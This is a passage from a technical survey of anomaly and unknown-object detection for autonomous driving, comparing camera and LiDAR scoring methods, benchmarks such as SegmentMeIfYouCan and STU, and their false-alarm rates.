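The truck's two high logits split the probability between them, so both scores based on probabilities rate a familiar vehicle as more unusual than the sofa. Maximum logit and energy avoid this because they keep the overall size of the logits, which the softmax discards. Their weakness is that typical logits differ between classes. Standardised max logits, a variant, corrects for this by subtracting each class's average and dividing by its spread. None of these methods helps if the network gives the sofa a car logit of 12, because all four scores would then rate it as a familiar car.

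The same scores work on any network that outputs class logits, and *DriveOSS* (2026) applies them to LiDAR points.

### AUROC, FPR95 and the rarity of obstacles

To evaluate a score, researchers vary the threshold. At each setting, the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of unfamiliar pixels flagged, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of normal pixels flagged. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the area under the plot of TPR against FPR:

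AUROC = ∫₀¹ TPR d(FPR)

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar pixel scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. FPR95 is the false positive rate at the point on the curve where the true positive rate reaches 95%, and a lower value is better.

AUROC and FPR95 can both make a poor result look good because obstacles cover so few pixels. In RoadObstacle21, one of two test sets in *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021), obstacles cover 0.12% of the pixels and the scored road surface covers 39%. In a 1920 by 1080 image, that is about 2,500 obstacle pixels and 810,000 road pixels. At an FPR95 of 1%, a model wrongly flags about 8,100 road pixels while catching about 2,400 obstacle pixels, so only 23% of the flagged pixels are correct. Pixel-level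 AP, which applies the usual precision and recall to pixels instead of boxes, reveals the problem. *OoDDINO* (2025) reports an AUROC of 93% for maximum softmax on the Fishyscapes Static test, but an AP of only 27%.

### Training with outlier examples

Another approach, called outlier exposure, trains the network on examples of unfamiliar objects. Researchers cut objects out of a general photo collection such as COCO and paste them into Cityscapes street images. Training uses the normal loss on the original pixels. One common method rewards high entropy on the pasted pixels, which pushes the probabilities towards an even spread. For the four-class network in the example, the target entropy on a pasted sofa would be log 4 ≈ 1.39 instead of 0.44.

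In the 2021 tests by Chan and colleagues, this entropy training reached a pixel AP of 85.5 on RoadAnomaly21, compared with 28.0 for maximum softmax. In Gong and colleagues' simulation, a related method called PEBAL cut FPR95 for trucks and buses to 18%, compared with 76% for standardised max logits. PEBAL's retraining slightly reduced mean IoU on the known classes, from 81.6 to 80.5. Other methods freeze the segmentation network and train a separate module for anomalies. This preserves accuracy on known classes, but the resulting anomaly map can disagree with the segmentation.

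Training on pasted objects may also teach networks a shortcut. Mu, Chen and Xu (2026) argue in *LARAD* that networks learn to spot foreign textures and then miss a familiar-looking object in a dangerous place, such as a traffic cone in the driving lane. They made over 6,000 training images by moving background objects from Cityscapes onto the road, so only the position was unusual. Adding these to two other sets of outlier images modestly raised pixel AP on RoadAnomaly, a set of 60 web photographs, from 92.1 to 94.1. The gain doesn't directly show that the network has learned where objects belong, and the model still flagged distant mountains as anomalies.

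### Regions that no class covers

Pixel scores often produce speckled maps, in which parts of one object count as familiar and others as unfamiliar. Newer methods score whole regions instead. Most build on Mask2Former, a segmentation network with a fixed number of outputs called queries, often 100. Query *i* produces class probabilities c_i(k) and a mask m_i(x), which gives a value between 0 and 1 for how strongly the query covers pixel *x*. The support for class *k* at that pixel is the sum over queries

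s_k(x) = Σ_i c_i(k) m_i(x)

RbA, short for "rejected by all", is a 2023 method that flags pixels with little support from any known class. In simplified form, its score is

RbA(x) = 1 − Σ_k s_k(x)

Suppose a sofa pixel has a mask value of 0.1 from a query that predicts road with probability 0.95, and a mask value of 0.3 from a query that predicts car with probability 0.4. Total support is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.215, so the score is 1 − 0.215, or about 0.79. On clear asphalt, a road probability of 0.99 and a mask value of 0.98 give a score of about 0.03. Unlike softmax probabilities, the supports don't have to add up to 1, so the network can leave a region without a class.

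RbA works without outlier examples, although light retraining on such examples improves its results. It still depends on the masks leaving the object uncovered. If the road mask extends across a flat piece of debris, the outlier score stays low and the model treats the debris as road.

Yan and Elger (2026), in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*, trace the outer boundary of the road mask, fill it in and look for gaps that the original mask left inside. Cars and pedestrians on the road also leave gaps, so CLIP compares each gap with descriptions of the 19 Cityscapes classes. If none matches with a confidence above 0.8, the method marks the region as an anomaly. The method needs no retraining, but it relies on one particular query always representing road, which Yan and Elger observed in their trained network. It also can't find objects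 that the road mask covers.

### Ten years of benchmarks

Lost and Found (2016) was the first dataset for segmenting small obstacles on the road. It has 2,104 images of objects staged on German streets, with labels only for the obstacles and the free road surface. It labels children and bicycles as anomalies, although both appear in Cityscapes training data. Chan and colleagues removed such images and tested older methods on the rest. Maximum softmax reached a pixel AP of 30, and a method that repaints the road and detects differences reached 83.

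Fishyscapes (2019) corrected part of Lost and Found and added labels beyond the road. This set has 100 public validation images and 275 private test images. Fishyscapes also has a Static set, with objects pasted into the images, that contains 30 public and 1,000 private images. StreetHazards (2019) places unfamiliar 3D models in CARLA scenes and has 1,500 test images. Its companion, BDD-Anomaly, uses real photographs but treats only motorcycles, trains and bicycles as anomalies.

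SegmentMeIfYouCan (2021) aimed for greater variety with real images. RoadAnomaly21 has 100 web photographs with 26 kinds of anomaly. The anomalies can appear anywhere in the image and cover 0.5% to 40% of it. RoadObstacle21 has 327 photographs of 31 kinds of obstacle on the road, including stuffed toys and tree stumps. The road surfaces vary, and some scenes have snow or were taken at night. The test labels for both datasets are private. The table compares early results with high scores from papers published in 2026. Each cell gives pixel AP and then FPR95, in percent.

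| Test | Maximum softmax, 2021 | Highest AP in the 2021 comparison | High score reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 5.6 / 40.5 | 64.9 / 30.9 | 93.6 / 0.5 |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 28.0 / 72.0 | 85.5 / 15.0 | 96.6 / 2.5 |
| RoadObstacle21 | 15.7 / 16.6 | 85.1 / 0.8 | 95.5 / 0.04 |

Mu and colleagues report the 2026 figures in the first two rows, the first for the existing method PixOOD and the second for their own method. *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) reports the result on RoadObstacle21 and an AP of 99.6 on the public Fishyscapes Static images.

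PixOOD's score on the Fishyscapes Lost and Found dataset is uncertain. Delić and colleagues give it an AP of 40.6, while Mu and colleagues list 93.6. The two papers cite different publications of the method, from 2024 and 2026, which may explain part of the gap. Other high scores on the dataset are 89.1 for UNO with SAFe's refinement step and 81.3 for SAFe itself. Whichever PixOOD score is correct, the best scores are far above those of 2021.

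SAFe uses no outlier examples. It starts from DINOv3, a general image network trained without labels, and leaves its weights unchanged. A smaller model learns how likely each internal feature is for every Cityscapes class, and an unlikely feature gets a high anomaly score. SAM3, a general-purpose segmentation network, then groups pixels into objects to make the scores within each object more consistent. Finally, SAM3 finds regions that match the words "road", "sidewalk", "terrain", "vegetation" and "sky", and SAFe sets their anomaly scores to the minimum.

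The last step helps on most tests but has a risk. On Fishyscapes Lost and Found, grouping and suppression together raised AP from 60.4 to 81.3, but FPR95 rose from 2.5% to 11.0%. A likely reason is that SAM3 sometimes includes a small obstacle in the road region, which erases the obstacle's score. That would bring back the original error of treating an object as background.

### Finding pixels and finding objects

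A model can have a high pixel AP and still miss many objects. The best method in the 2021 comparison had a pixel AP of 85.1 and an FPR95 of 0.8% on RoadObstacle21. At the threshold that Chan and colleagues used to turn its scores into regions, it missed 136 of the 388 obstacles, even with a lenient overlap requirement of 0.25. Objects that appear large in the image dominate pixel measures. A sofa 10 m away covers about 16 times as many pixels as the same sofa at 40 m, so a model can score well by finding the near one, although finding the distant one matters more for braking in time.

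*OoDIS* (Nekrasov, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) relabelled Fishyscapes Lost and Found, RoadAnomaly21 and RoadObstacle21 so that every object has its own mask and box. The test has 787 images and includes objects as small as 10 pixels. Its AP counts objects instead of pixels and averages over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. UGainS, the best of the first three methods, uses RbA to find suspicious points and a general segmentation network to outline the objects around them. It reached an AP of 25.2, compared with 13.7 and 0.2 for the other two. On RoadAnomaly21 alone, UGainS scored 11.4, although papers report pixel APs above 90 for RbA on the same images.

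Delić and colleagues raised the object scores to 32.6 on Fishyscapes, 17.7 on RoadAnomaly21 and 41.7 on RoadObstacle21. The average, weighted by number of images as in the original benchmark, is 35.5. Strict overlap thresholds account for part of the remaining gap. With an IoU threshold of 0.5 alone, SAFe scores 66.7 on RoadObstacle21. A rough outline might be enough for braking, but even at this threshold the score is a third below the maximum. Nekrasov and colleagues note that when objects are located with boxes instead of masks, open-vocabulary detectors clearly beat conventional anomaly detectors but leave plenty of room for improvement.

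Very small obstacles remain difficult even for models with excellent scores on other benchmarks. The model by Mu and colleagues leads on RoadAnomaly21 but has an FPR95 of 11.6% on Fishyscapes Lost and Found. Mu and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's tiny, isolated objects, which have little surrounding layout for the model to use.

### Changed conditions and limited time

The main results largely exclude bad weather. Chan and colleagues collected 85 extra obstacle images at night and in extreme weather, such as snowstorms, but left them out of their main experiments because they differed so much from the training data. Gong and colleagues found that an image's average anomaly score shifted markedly in simulated rain and fog, even when the scene contained only familiar classes. A vehicle could use this shift to detect that conditions have changed. But a threshold set in clear weather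 may then flag ordinary road as an obstacle, and raising it to stop the false alarms may cause the model to miss real obstacles.

Training location can matter just as much. Delić and colleagues used ISSU, a 2025 benchmark with its own training images, to compare models trained on those images with models trained on Cityscapes. In its static obstacle test, RbA's false positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95) was 1.7% with ISSU training and 68.9% with Cityscapes training. SAFe's was 1.5% and 1.7%, which suggests that general image features help when the place changes. On ISSU's broader test of anomalies anywhere in the scene, however, SAFe trained on Cityscapes had an AP of 32.1, compared with 56.4 for RbA, although its FPR95 was also far lower.

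The models also differ greatly in speed. SAFe takes 7.7 seconds to process an image of 1024 by 2048 pixels on a workstation graphics card, and a car at 50 km/h travels 107 m in that time. Mu and colleagues report 0.073 seconds, or about 1 m of travel, on a different card and at a lower resolution. SAFe's accuracy therefore indicates how much information about unseen objects camera images contain, but SAFe is currently too slow to use while driving.

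RoadAnomaly21 also does not test ordinary driving without obstacles, since every photograph in it contains an anomaly. Even SAFe's FPR95 of 0.04% on RoadObstacle21 corresponds to about 320 wrongly flagged road pixels per image. These would be easy to filter out if they were scattered across the image, but a single cluster of them would be larger than the smallest obstacles in the dataset, which cover about 50 pixels.

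### Unknown objects as 3D boxes

An anomaly mask shows where an object is in the image but not how far away it is. *Towards Camera Open-set 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving Scenarios* (He, Li and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with OS-Det3D, a training method for camera detectors that output 3D boxes. The method uses LiDAR during training, but the finished detector needs only cameras.

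In the first stage, a LiDAR network learns to propose boxes around anything with an object-like shape. It gives each box an objectness score, which estimates how accurately the box captures an object's position and dimensions. The method removes boxes that overlap labelled objects and keeps the 30 best. In the second stage, it checks how strongly the camera detector's bird's-eye-view features respond inside each box, because a strong response suggests a known class. The combined score is

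s = s_obj × (1 − s_feature)

A box with an objectness of 0.8 and a feature response of 0.2 scores 0.64. If the response is 0.9, as it might be for an unlabelled car, the score drops to 0.08. The ten highest-scoring boxes become training labels for a new class, "unknown", whereas the usual loss would have treated them as background.

He et al. tested the method on nuScenes, using two ways of splitting its classes into known and unknown. The closed-set baseline, BEVFormer, cannot report unknown objects. The supervised version, trained with labels for the "unknown" classes, indicates how well the same detector could perform.

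| Known classes | Model | AR, unknown | AP, unknown | Mean AP, known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Closed-set BEVFormer | 0 | 0 | 43.0 |
| 3 | With OS-Det3D | 23.2 | 0.7 | 45.1 |
| 3 | Supervised | 52.5 | 20.5 | 44.6 |
| 5 | Closed-set BEVFormer | 0 | 0 | 43.1 |
| 5 | With OS-Det3D | 31.8 | 4.2 | 43.4 |
| 5 | Supervised | 52.3 | 42.6 | 43.1 |

The detector could now find some unknown objects without losing accuracy on known ones. A simpler LiDAR network that only learned to separate objects from background had an average recall of 16.7 and 25.9, so the shape and feature scores add about six points. However, an AP of 0.7 or 4.2 means that false alarms heavily outnumber or outrank the correct boxes, so a vehicle that braked for every "unknown" box would keep stopping unnecessarily.

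The test is also easier than one using objects that were absent from the training recordings. The unknown classes include trucks, buses and traffic cones, which appear throughout the nuScenes training recordings but are not labeled in this experiment. The LiDAR network can therefore pick out the same kinds of object that appear in the test and turn them into training examples.

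## How LiDAR models respond to unseen objects

LiDAR measures the distance to an unfamiliar object directly, but a small, distant object may return only a few points. A network trained on cars, people and road can easily mistake the points for one of those classes.

### How many points an object returns

If a scanner spreads *n* beams over a vertical field of view θ, neighbouring beams are on average θ/(n − 1) apart. On an upright surface at distance *d*, the gap between scan lines is therefore about

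gap = d × tan(θ / (n − 1))

KITTI's 64-beam scanner covers about 27° vertically, so its beams are 0.43° apart and its scan lines are 0.37 m apart at 50 m. The 32-beam scanner in nuScenes covers about 40°, so its beams are 1.29° apart and its scan lines are 1.13 m apart at that distance. These spacings are averages, since some scanners space their beams unevenly.

At 50 m, the 64-beam scanner hits an object half a metre high with one or two scan lines. The 32-beam scanner's lines are 1.13 m apart at that distance, so it hits the object with one line or none, and the chance of a hit is about 44% (0.5/1.13). If the scanner takes a measurement every 0.2° as it turns, points along a line are 0.17 m apart, and an object half a metre wide gets about three per line. The 64-beam scanner would then record about four points on the object at 50 m, compared with about 95 at 10 m, because the count falls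 with the square of the distance.

Flat debris is even harder to detect because the beams strike the road at a shallow angle. If the 64-beam scanner sits 1.7 m above the road and one of its lines lands 50 m ahead, the neighbouring lines land about 9 m nearer and 14 m farther away. A plank lying between two lines may return nothing. Successive sweeps from a moving vehicle fill some of these gaps, but most published tests score one sweep at a time.

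### The STU dataset

The *Spotting the Unexpected* (STU) dataset (Nekrasov et al., 2025) contains real LiDAR recordings of unusual objects on roads. Such data is scarce, and the review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) gives this scarcity as the main reason LiDAR methods still have so much room to develop.

STU has 70 sequences with unusual objects. Nekrasov and colleagues staged 68 of them with items such as chairs, buckets, ladders, surfboards and stuffed animals. The other two show objects they came across in ordinary traffic, including a bucket on a highway. The public validation set has 19 sequences (1,960 sweeps), and the test set, whose labels are private, has 51 (8,022 sweeps). Two further sequences contain only familiar objects. The scanner's 128 beams are spread over 45°, so the average gap between beams at 50 m is 0.31 m, only slightly smaller than KITTI's.

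Objects in STU have fewer than 50 points on average and are typically less than a metre high. Annotators labelled objects up to 150 m away, but the benchmark scores only points within 50 m and objects with at least five points. The distance limit comes from SemanticKITTI, the main training dataset, whose labels stop at 50 m. The five-point minimum restricts the test to objects that a model could reasonably detect. These limits remove many of the hardest cases. The distance limit also makes the test more relevant to city streets than to highways, since a car at 100 km/h that brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 55 m to stop, even with no reaction time.

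Nekrasov and colleagues tested five scores on Mask4Former-3D, a LiDAR segmentation network that, like Mask2Former, predicts a mask and a class for each query. Maximum logit and RbA work as they do for images. A deep ensemble combines three separately trained networks, so differences between their predictions can reveal an unfamiliar object. Monte Carlo dropout runs part of one network 50 times with randomly chosen units switched off. A void classifier learns an extra class from the unlabelled points in the training data.

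All five methods did badly on the test set. The ensemble had the highest point-level AP, 5.17%, and an FPR95 of 58%. Maximum logit had an AP of 0.95% and an FPR95 of 81%.

### False flags in a sweep of 100,000 points

As with camera images, unusual objects are so rare that an FPR95 of 58% means far more false alarms than correct detections. Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *ReinSeg*, counted 193,879,969 scored points in the STU validation set, of which 87,499 belong to unusual objects, an average of about 45 per 99,000-point sweep.

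Take round figures of 50 unusual points in a sweep of 100,000. At the threshold that catches 95% of them, the ensemble finds about 48 and wrongly flags

0.58 × 99,950 ≈ 58,000

normal points. Only about one flag in 1,200 is correct. For half the flags to be correct at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to 48/99,950, or about 0.05%. Random scores would have an AP of about 0.05%, so the ensemble is roughly a hundred times better than chance and still far too unreliable to trigger braking.

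### Scoring whole objects

STU also checks how well a method finds complete objects. A predicted object counts as a true positive (TP) if its IoU with a real one exceeds 0.5. The remaining predictions are false positives (FP), and the remaining real objects are false negatives (FN). Segmentation quality (SQ) is the average IoU of the matched pairs. Two measures combine it with the counts:

Panoptic quality (PQ) = SQ × TP / (TP + ½FP + ½FN)

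Unknown quality (UQ) = SQ × TP / (TP + FN)

UQ reflects how many objects a method finds, while PQ also penalises false alarms. Suppose a road has ten unusual objects and a method predicts 14, five of which are correct matches with an average IoU of 0.8. PQ is then 0.8 × 5/12 = 0.33, and UQ is 0.8 × 5/10 = 0.40. If the method predicts 200 objects and still gets only those five right, PQ drops to 0.04 but UQ stays at 0.40.

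The table gives the results on the test set in percent. The last column follows from the reported recall and PQ figures.

| Score | Point AP | FPR95 | Objects found | UQ | PQ | False objects per correct one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 5.2 | 58 | 16.8 | 14.2 | 8.8 | 12 |
| Void classifier | 3.9 | 79 | 17.6 | 14.9 | 6.9 | 18 |
| Maximum logit | 0.95 | 81 | 26.1 | 21.7 | 1.8 | 89 |
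| RbA | 0.81 | 100 | 24.0 | 20.0 | 2.7 | 57 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.11 | 82 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 57 |

Maximum logit found the most objects, but it also predicted 89 false ones for every correct one. Adding the void classifier's extra class cut PQ on familiar classes from 52.7 to 27.0 in the STU recordings.

### A chair labelled as a vehicle

In one STU scene, the network labelled a chair on the road as "other-vehicle" with high confidence, so maximum logit rated it as familiar. Nekrasov and colleagues found that the network often confidently labelled large unusual objects as vehicles or pedestrians. They attribute this confidence partly to the surroundings. A chair in the lane is a compact group of points standing on the road, and in the training data such groups were nearly always vehicles or people. An ensemble can help because its three networks may choose different wrong classes.

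A vehicle would probably still brake for a chair labelled "other-vehicle", although it might predict that the chair will move away. But it would have no reason to brake for an object labelled as road. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) shows an example in which a closed-set network labelled an armchair in the lane as road surface.

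The ensemble's AP fell sharply with distance, from 8.5% for points 10 to 20 m away to 0.4% at 30 to 40 m and 0.03% at 40 to 50 m. It was also higher in sequences with the largest objects (14.4%) than in those with the smallest (2.5%).

Point density is only part of the explanation. Nekrasov and colleagues also applied camera methods to the front images and scored the LiDAR points in the same view. RbA reached an AP of 37.1% with images and 1.6% with the LiDAR network on the validation set. The comparison is loose because the networks had different training data and the camera test covered only the front view. The camera version also had an FPR95 of 75%. Even so, the comparison suggests that colour and texture help separate debris from road when the LiDAR points are too sparse to distinguish them by shape.

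### Training on raised patches of road

Outlier exposure is harder with LiDAR than with images because pasted objects fit poorly into a point cloud. *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) avoids pasting by reshaping points already in the sweep. The method, REL, selects a round patch of road, pulls its far side towards the sensor and lifts each point by a random height. If the patch stretches from 20 to 22 m away, the strongest setting moves the far edge to 20 m, which turns the patch into a compact lump. A weaker setting moves the edge only to 21.5 m and leaves a flatter shape. REL labels the reshaped points as unfamiliar during training.

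For *K* known classes, REL gives each point *K* ordinary logits and *K* extra ones that should be high for unfamiliar objects. The score is

ΔE = log (Σ exp(extra logits) / Σ exp(ordinary logits))

A point on a sofa might have ordinary logits of 1, 0, 4 and 1 and extra logits of 5, 2, 1 and 1. The exponentials add up to 61 for the ordinary logits and 161 for the extra ones, so the score is log(161/61) = 0.97. A positive score means the evidence for "unfamiliar" outweighs the combined evidence for all the known classes.

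The same group's 2026 method, Neural Distribution Prior (NDP), changes both the synthetic objects and the score. It lifts road points according to Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern from computer graphics, which produces more varied bumps. It also multiplies the score by a learned weight that depends on the pattern of logits. The weight is meant to correct for class imbalance, since training data contains far more points on roads and buildings than on bicycles, and networks tend to make less confident predictions for rare classes.

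NDP reached an AP of 61.3% and an FPR95 of 3.3% on the STU test set, compared with 5.2% and 58% for the ensemble. Most of the gain seems to come from the synthetic bumps. On the validation set, the full method had an AP of 74.2%, and it still reached 58.7% with a fixed weight in place of the learned one. A version trained only on the unlabelled objects in the original data reached 2.1%. Li and colleagues attribute this to the small variety of such objects, many of which are bins, parking meters and lamps. Unlike the void classifier, NDP hardly changed PQ on familiar classes, scoring 52.4 on STU compared with 52.7 for the standard network.

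NDP's object-level results are much weaker than its AP suggests. It found only 25.6% of the test objects and had a PQ of 25.0, with about 1.5 false objects for each correct one. Poor outlines explain part of the difference. If an object has ten points and the method flags six of them plus three road points, the IoU is 6/13, or 0.46, and the benchmark counts the object as missed, although a vehicle might still brake for it. Li and colleagues mention such boundary errors as a limitation.

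NDP found 50.5% of the objects in STU's validation set, about twice its share on the test set. Maximum logit found 26.6% of the validation objects and 26.1% of the test objects, so the test objects do not seem to be generally harder to find. Li and colleagues compared versions of NDP on the validation set and may have chosen settings that suit that set unusually well. Synthetic bumps also resemble STU's objects in that both rise from the road, so the results are weaker evidence about objects such as a pole sticking out from the back of a truck.

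Later work relies even more on synthetic objects. *Reconstruction-Guided Dual-Branch Learning for LiDAR Anomalous Object Detection* (2026) describes a model trained on 449 normal sweeps and 1,764 synthetic examples, half of them made with the Perlin method.

### Measuring distance from known classes

A model can also learn only what familiar points look like. LIDO, presented in *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (Mosco, Fusaro and Pretto, 2026), works this way and needs no real or synthetic examples of unfamiliar objects.

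For each known class, LIDO stores a prototype, which is the average feature vector of the points that the network classified correctly, weighted by confidence. Training pulls the features of each class towards its prototype. A second output learns to give known points long feature vectors, on the assumption that an unfamiliar point will produce a short one. At test time, LIDO averages two scores. Apart from a rescaling step, they are

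s₁ = (1 − highest cosine similarity to a prototype) × entropy

s₂ = max(0, 1 − ‖f‖² / r)

where entropy runs from 0 to 1, *f* is the second feature vector and *r* is a fixed threshold of 5. A point on a chair might have a highest similarity of 0.6, an entropy of 0.5 and a squared length of 2. Its scores are 0.20 and 0.60, which average 0.40. A road point with a similarity of 0.98, an entropy of 0.05 and a squared length of 6 scores almost zero.

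The two scores complement each other. On the STU validation set, each alone had an AP of about 15% to 17%, and together they reached 27.5%. On the test set, LIDO had an AP of 15.0% and an FPR95 of 34%. That AP is well below NDP's but about three times the ensemble's. LIDO was trained only on SemanticKITTI, without the STU sequence that Nekrasov and colleagues included.

LIDO is also fast. Mosco and colleagues measured 38 milliseconds per sweep, well under the 100 milliseconds between sweeps of a scanner that turns ten times a second. The ensemble took 287 milliseconds, even with its networks running in parallel. Simpler scores add very little time. In *DriveOSS*, five of them, including maximum softmax and energy, each added at most 0.25 milliseconds to segmentation networks that took between 51 and 180 milliseconds.

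### Adding cameras to a LiDAR score

Zhang and colleagues added STU's eight camera images to LIDO. For each occupied cell of the overhead grid, their method, ReinSeg, searches the images for relevant features and uses them to adjust the LiDAR features of the points in that cell. ReinSeg limits the adjustment to 10% of the original feature vector's length so that the images cannot override the LiDAR measurement. Without this limit, AP fell to 18.4%.

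The table compares results on the validation set. The last column applies each FPR95 to an average sweep of 99,000 points.

| Method | Sensors | AP | FPR95 | Normal points flagged per sweep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | LiDAR | 6.9 | 37.3 | 36,900 |
| REL | LiDAR | 10.7 | 11.6 | 11,500 |
| LIDO | LiDAR | 27.5 | 34.9 | 34,500 |
| ReinSeg | LiDAR and 8 cameras | 35.7 | 10.6 | 10,500 |
| NDP | LiDAR | 74.2 | 1.4 | 1,400 |

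Zhang and colleagues leave NDP out of their comparison, although its AP on the same validation set is about twice ReinSeg's. Camera images also account for only part of ReinSeg's lead over LIDO. Before adding images, Zhang and colleagues adapted LIDO to STU's normal recordings and trained it with artificial outlier features, which raised AP to 30.0% and cut FPR95 to 12.9%. An extra network layer without image input brought AP to 33.0%. When they gave the finished model images from another part of the same drive, at least 25 m away, AP fell only from 35.7% to 35.0%. Images of the current scene therefore contribute something, but much of the improvement comes from additional training.

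### Real sweeps with inserted objects

STU covers one sensor and a few staged roads. To test other scanners, Mosco and colleagues inserted 3D models of everyday objects into sweeps from nuScenes, SemanticPOSS and SemanticKITTI. They excluded models that overlapped with objects in the driving datasets.

Their procedure addresses two common flaws of pasted objects, missing shadows and unrealistic intensities. It projects the combined points onto the scanner's grid of beam directions, so the object has the right point pattern and can hide what is behind it. It then calculates each point's intensity from the material, surface angle and distance. The objects are still synthetic, so a model might detect small irregularities in them.

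Each dataset has a version with at most one object per sweep, always on the road, and a harder version with several objects, which may also be on pavements or in parking areas. The table shows AP followed by FPR95 for the single-object versions, and the mean IoU on familiar classes for a standard network and for LIDO.

| Dataset | Beams | Deep ensemble | LIDO | Familiar classes, standard / LIDO |
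|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticPOSS-OoD | 40 | 0.8 / 58.1 | 4.0 / 45.1 | 57.1 / 55.6 |
| SemanticKITTI-OoD | 64 | 6.2 / 27.7 | 10.6 / 31.2 | 65.0 / 61.3 |
| nuScenes-OoD | 32 | 18.3 / 34.6 | 6.8 / 39.7 | 72.8 / 60.6 |

Whether LIDO or the ensemble performs better depends on the dataset. LIDO had the higher AP on two datasets, but on nuScenes the ensemble's AP was nearly three times as high, and LIDO lost 12 points of accuracy on familiar classes. Mosco and colleagues suggest that 32 beams provide too few points to build good prototypes. The number of beams can't fully explain the results, because the ensemble achieved its best AP with the sparsest scanner. AP also depends on how many unusual points a dataset contains, so it is safer to compare methods on one dataset than to compare results across datasets.

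### Scores attached to boxes

For a detector, the OOD score applies to a box instead of a point. Huang and colleagues tested whether such a score could separate wrong boxes around unfamiliar objects from correct boxes around familiar ones. They trained PointPillars on KITTI's cars, pedestrians and cyclists, then pasted in objects from four sources.

The study compared class probabilities with scores based on the detector's internal features. A normalising flow is a network trained on the feature vectors of known objects to estimate how probable a new one is. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a feature vector is from the average of the nearest class, relative to that class's spread. The table shows AUROC in percent.

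| Pasted objects | Maximum softmax | Entropy | Normalising flow | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the CARLA simulator | 96.0 | 85.3 | 93.6 | 88.3 |
| KITTI objects that the benchmark ignores | 95.6 | 78.7 | 85.8 | 86.3 |
| KITTI background detected as pedestrians | 82.8 | 86.9 | 91.7 | 72.5 |
| Unusual Waymo vehicles, such as diggers | 83.2 | 80.6 | 85.4 | 88.3 |
| All | 90.0 | 83.5 | 90.3 | 83.8 |

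Maximum softmax and the normalising flow perform almost equally overall, but they flag different objects. The flow is much better at flagging bike racks, potted plants and signs that the detector misclassifies as pedestrians. Softmax does poorly on these because the detector is often confident in those misclassifications. The Mahalanobis distance is best for unusual vehicles. Huang and colleagues conclude that detecting unseen objects may require several scores, although they did not test a combination.

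Kösel and colleagues used real objects instead of pasted ones, withholding nine rare nuScenes classes from training. They also proposed a small network that classifies each detected box as known or unknown. Its inputs are the detector's features at the centre of the box, the box's position and dimensions, and the detector's class outputs. The network adds about 2 milliseconds of runtime and leaves the detector unchanged.

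The training data for this network included synthetic unknown objects made by rescaling known ones. Half of the labelled objects with at least five points had their length, width and height changed independently. Each dimension had an 80% chance of shrinking to between 0.1 and 0.5 times its original size and a 20% chance of growing to between 1.5 and 3 times. A car 4.2 m long, 1.7 m wide and 1.5 m high might become 1.3 m long, 0.7 m wide and 3 m high, which doesn't look like any class in nuScenes.

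Their FPR95 is the share of unknown objects that a method accepts as known when its threshold accepts 95% of known objects, which reverses the roles of known and unknown in the segmentation tests. With the CenterPoint detector, it was 37% for the rescaling method, 45% for maximum softmax and 74% for energy. The normalising flow, which had done best in the tests by Huang and colleagues, was the worst at 86%. The detector, dataset and objects all differed, so the change in ranking has no single explanation, but it is a reason not to choose a score from one benchmark.

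Even the best result implies many false alarms. The nuScenes validation set has 204,528 labelled objects from known classes and 4,513 from the withheld ones. If the detector found all these objects, the threshold would mark about 10,200 known objects and 2,800 unknown ones as unknown, so roughly one mark in five would be correct.

### Comparing LiDAR features with text

The rescaled objects are variations on cars and people, so they may not prepare a model for something very different. *ALOOD* (Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests a method that needs no synthetic objects and uses only the text half of CLIP.

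During training, ALOOD writes a sentence for each labelled object, such as "This object is a pedestrian", and in some cases adds its position, size and heading. CLIP converts the sentence into a vector, and a small network learns to map the detector's features for that object to a similar vector. At test time, ALOOD compares the vector **v** of each detected object with the text vectors **t** of the ten known classes. The familiarity score is

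s = ‖**v**‖ × max_i cos(**v**, **t**_i)

A car with a vector of length 10 and a highest similarity of 0.9 would score 9, while a stroller with a length of 6 and a similarity of 0.6 would score 3.6. ALOOD marks objects with low scores as unknown without identifying them. The ten class vectors never change, so the vehicle does not need to run CLIP.

The 2026 tests used two versions of CenterPoint, one with voxels and one with pillars. Each table cell lists FPR95, then AP for unknown objects.

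| Method | Voxel version | Pillar version |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 73.8 / 5.3 | 89.2 / 5.7 |
| Maximum logit | 55.9 / 10.0 | 66.9 / 11.2 |
| Maximum softmax | 44.6 / 13.7 | 46.0 / 19.3 |
| Rescaled objects | 37.0 / 24.7 | 66.7 / 10.2 |
| ALOOD | 37.3 / 21.5 | 38.8 / 24.7 |

ALOOD works about equally well with both detectors. The rescaling method loses its advantage with the pillar detector and performs worse than maximum softmax, which requires no extra training. The rescaling method may have overfitted to the voxel detector.

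Much of ALOOD's benefit seems to depend on measurements that LiDAR provides directly, such as the implausible size of a supposed "pedestrian". The results do not show that language is what makes the method work. When Kösel and colleagues withheld the box's position and dimensions from the small network, FPR95 with the voxel detector rose to 46.4% and AP fell to 13.1%, slightly worse than maximum softmax.

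### Objects without a box

Methods that score detections cannot flag objects that the detector missed. Kösel and colleagues give the example of a deer, which a detector trained without animals may misclassify or miss entirely. Their metrics include only boxes whose centre lies within 0.5 m of a labelled object, and Huang and colleagues likewise kept only the pasted objects that the detector had found. An FPR95 of 37% therefore means that the method recognises 63% of the unknown objects that received a well-placed box. If only half of all unknown objects received such a box, the method would flag about 32% of all unknown objects.

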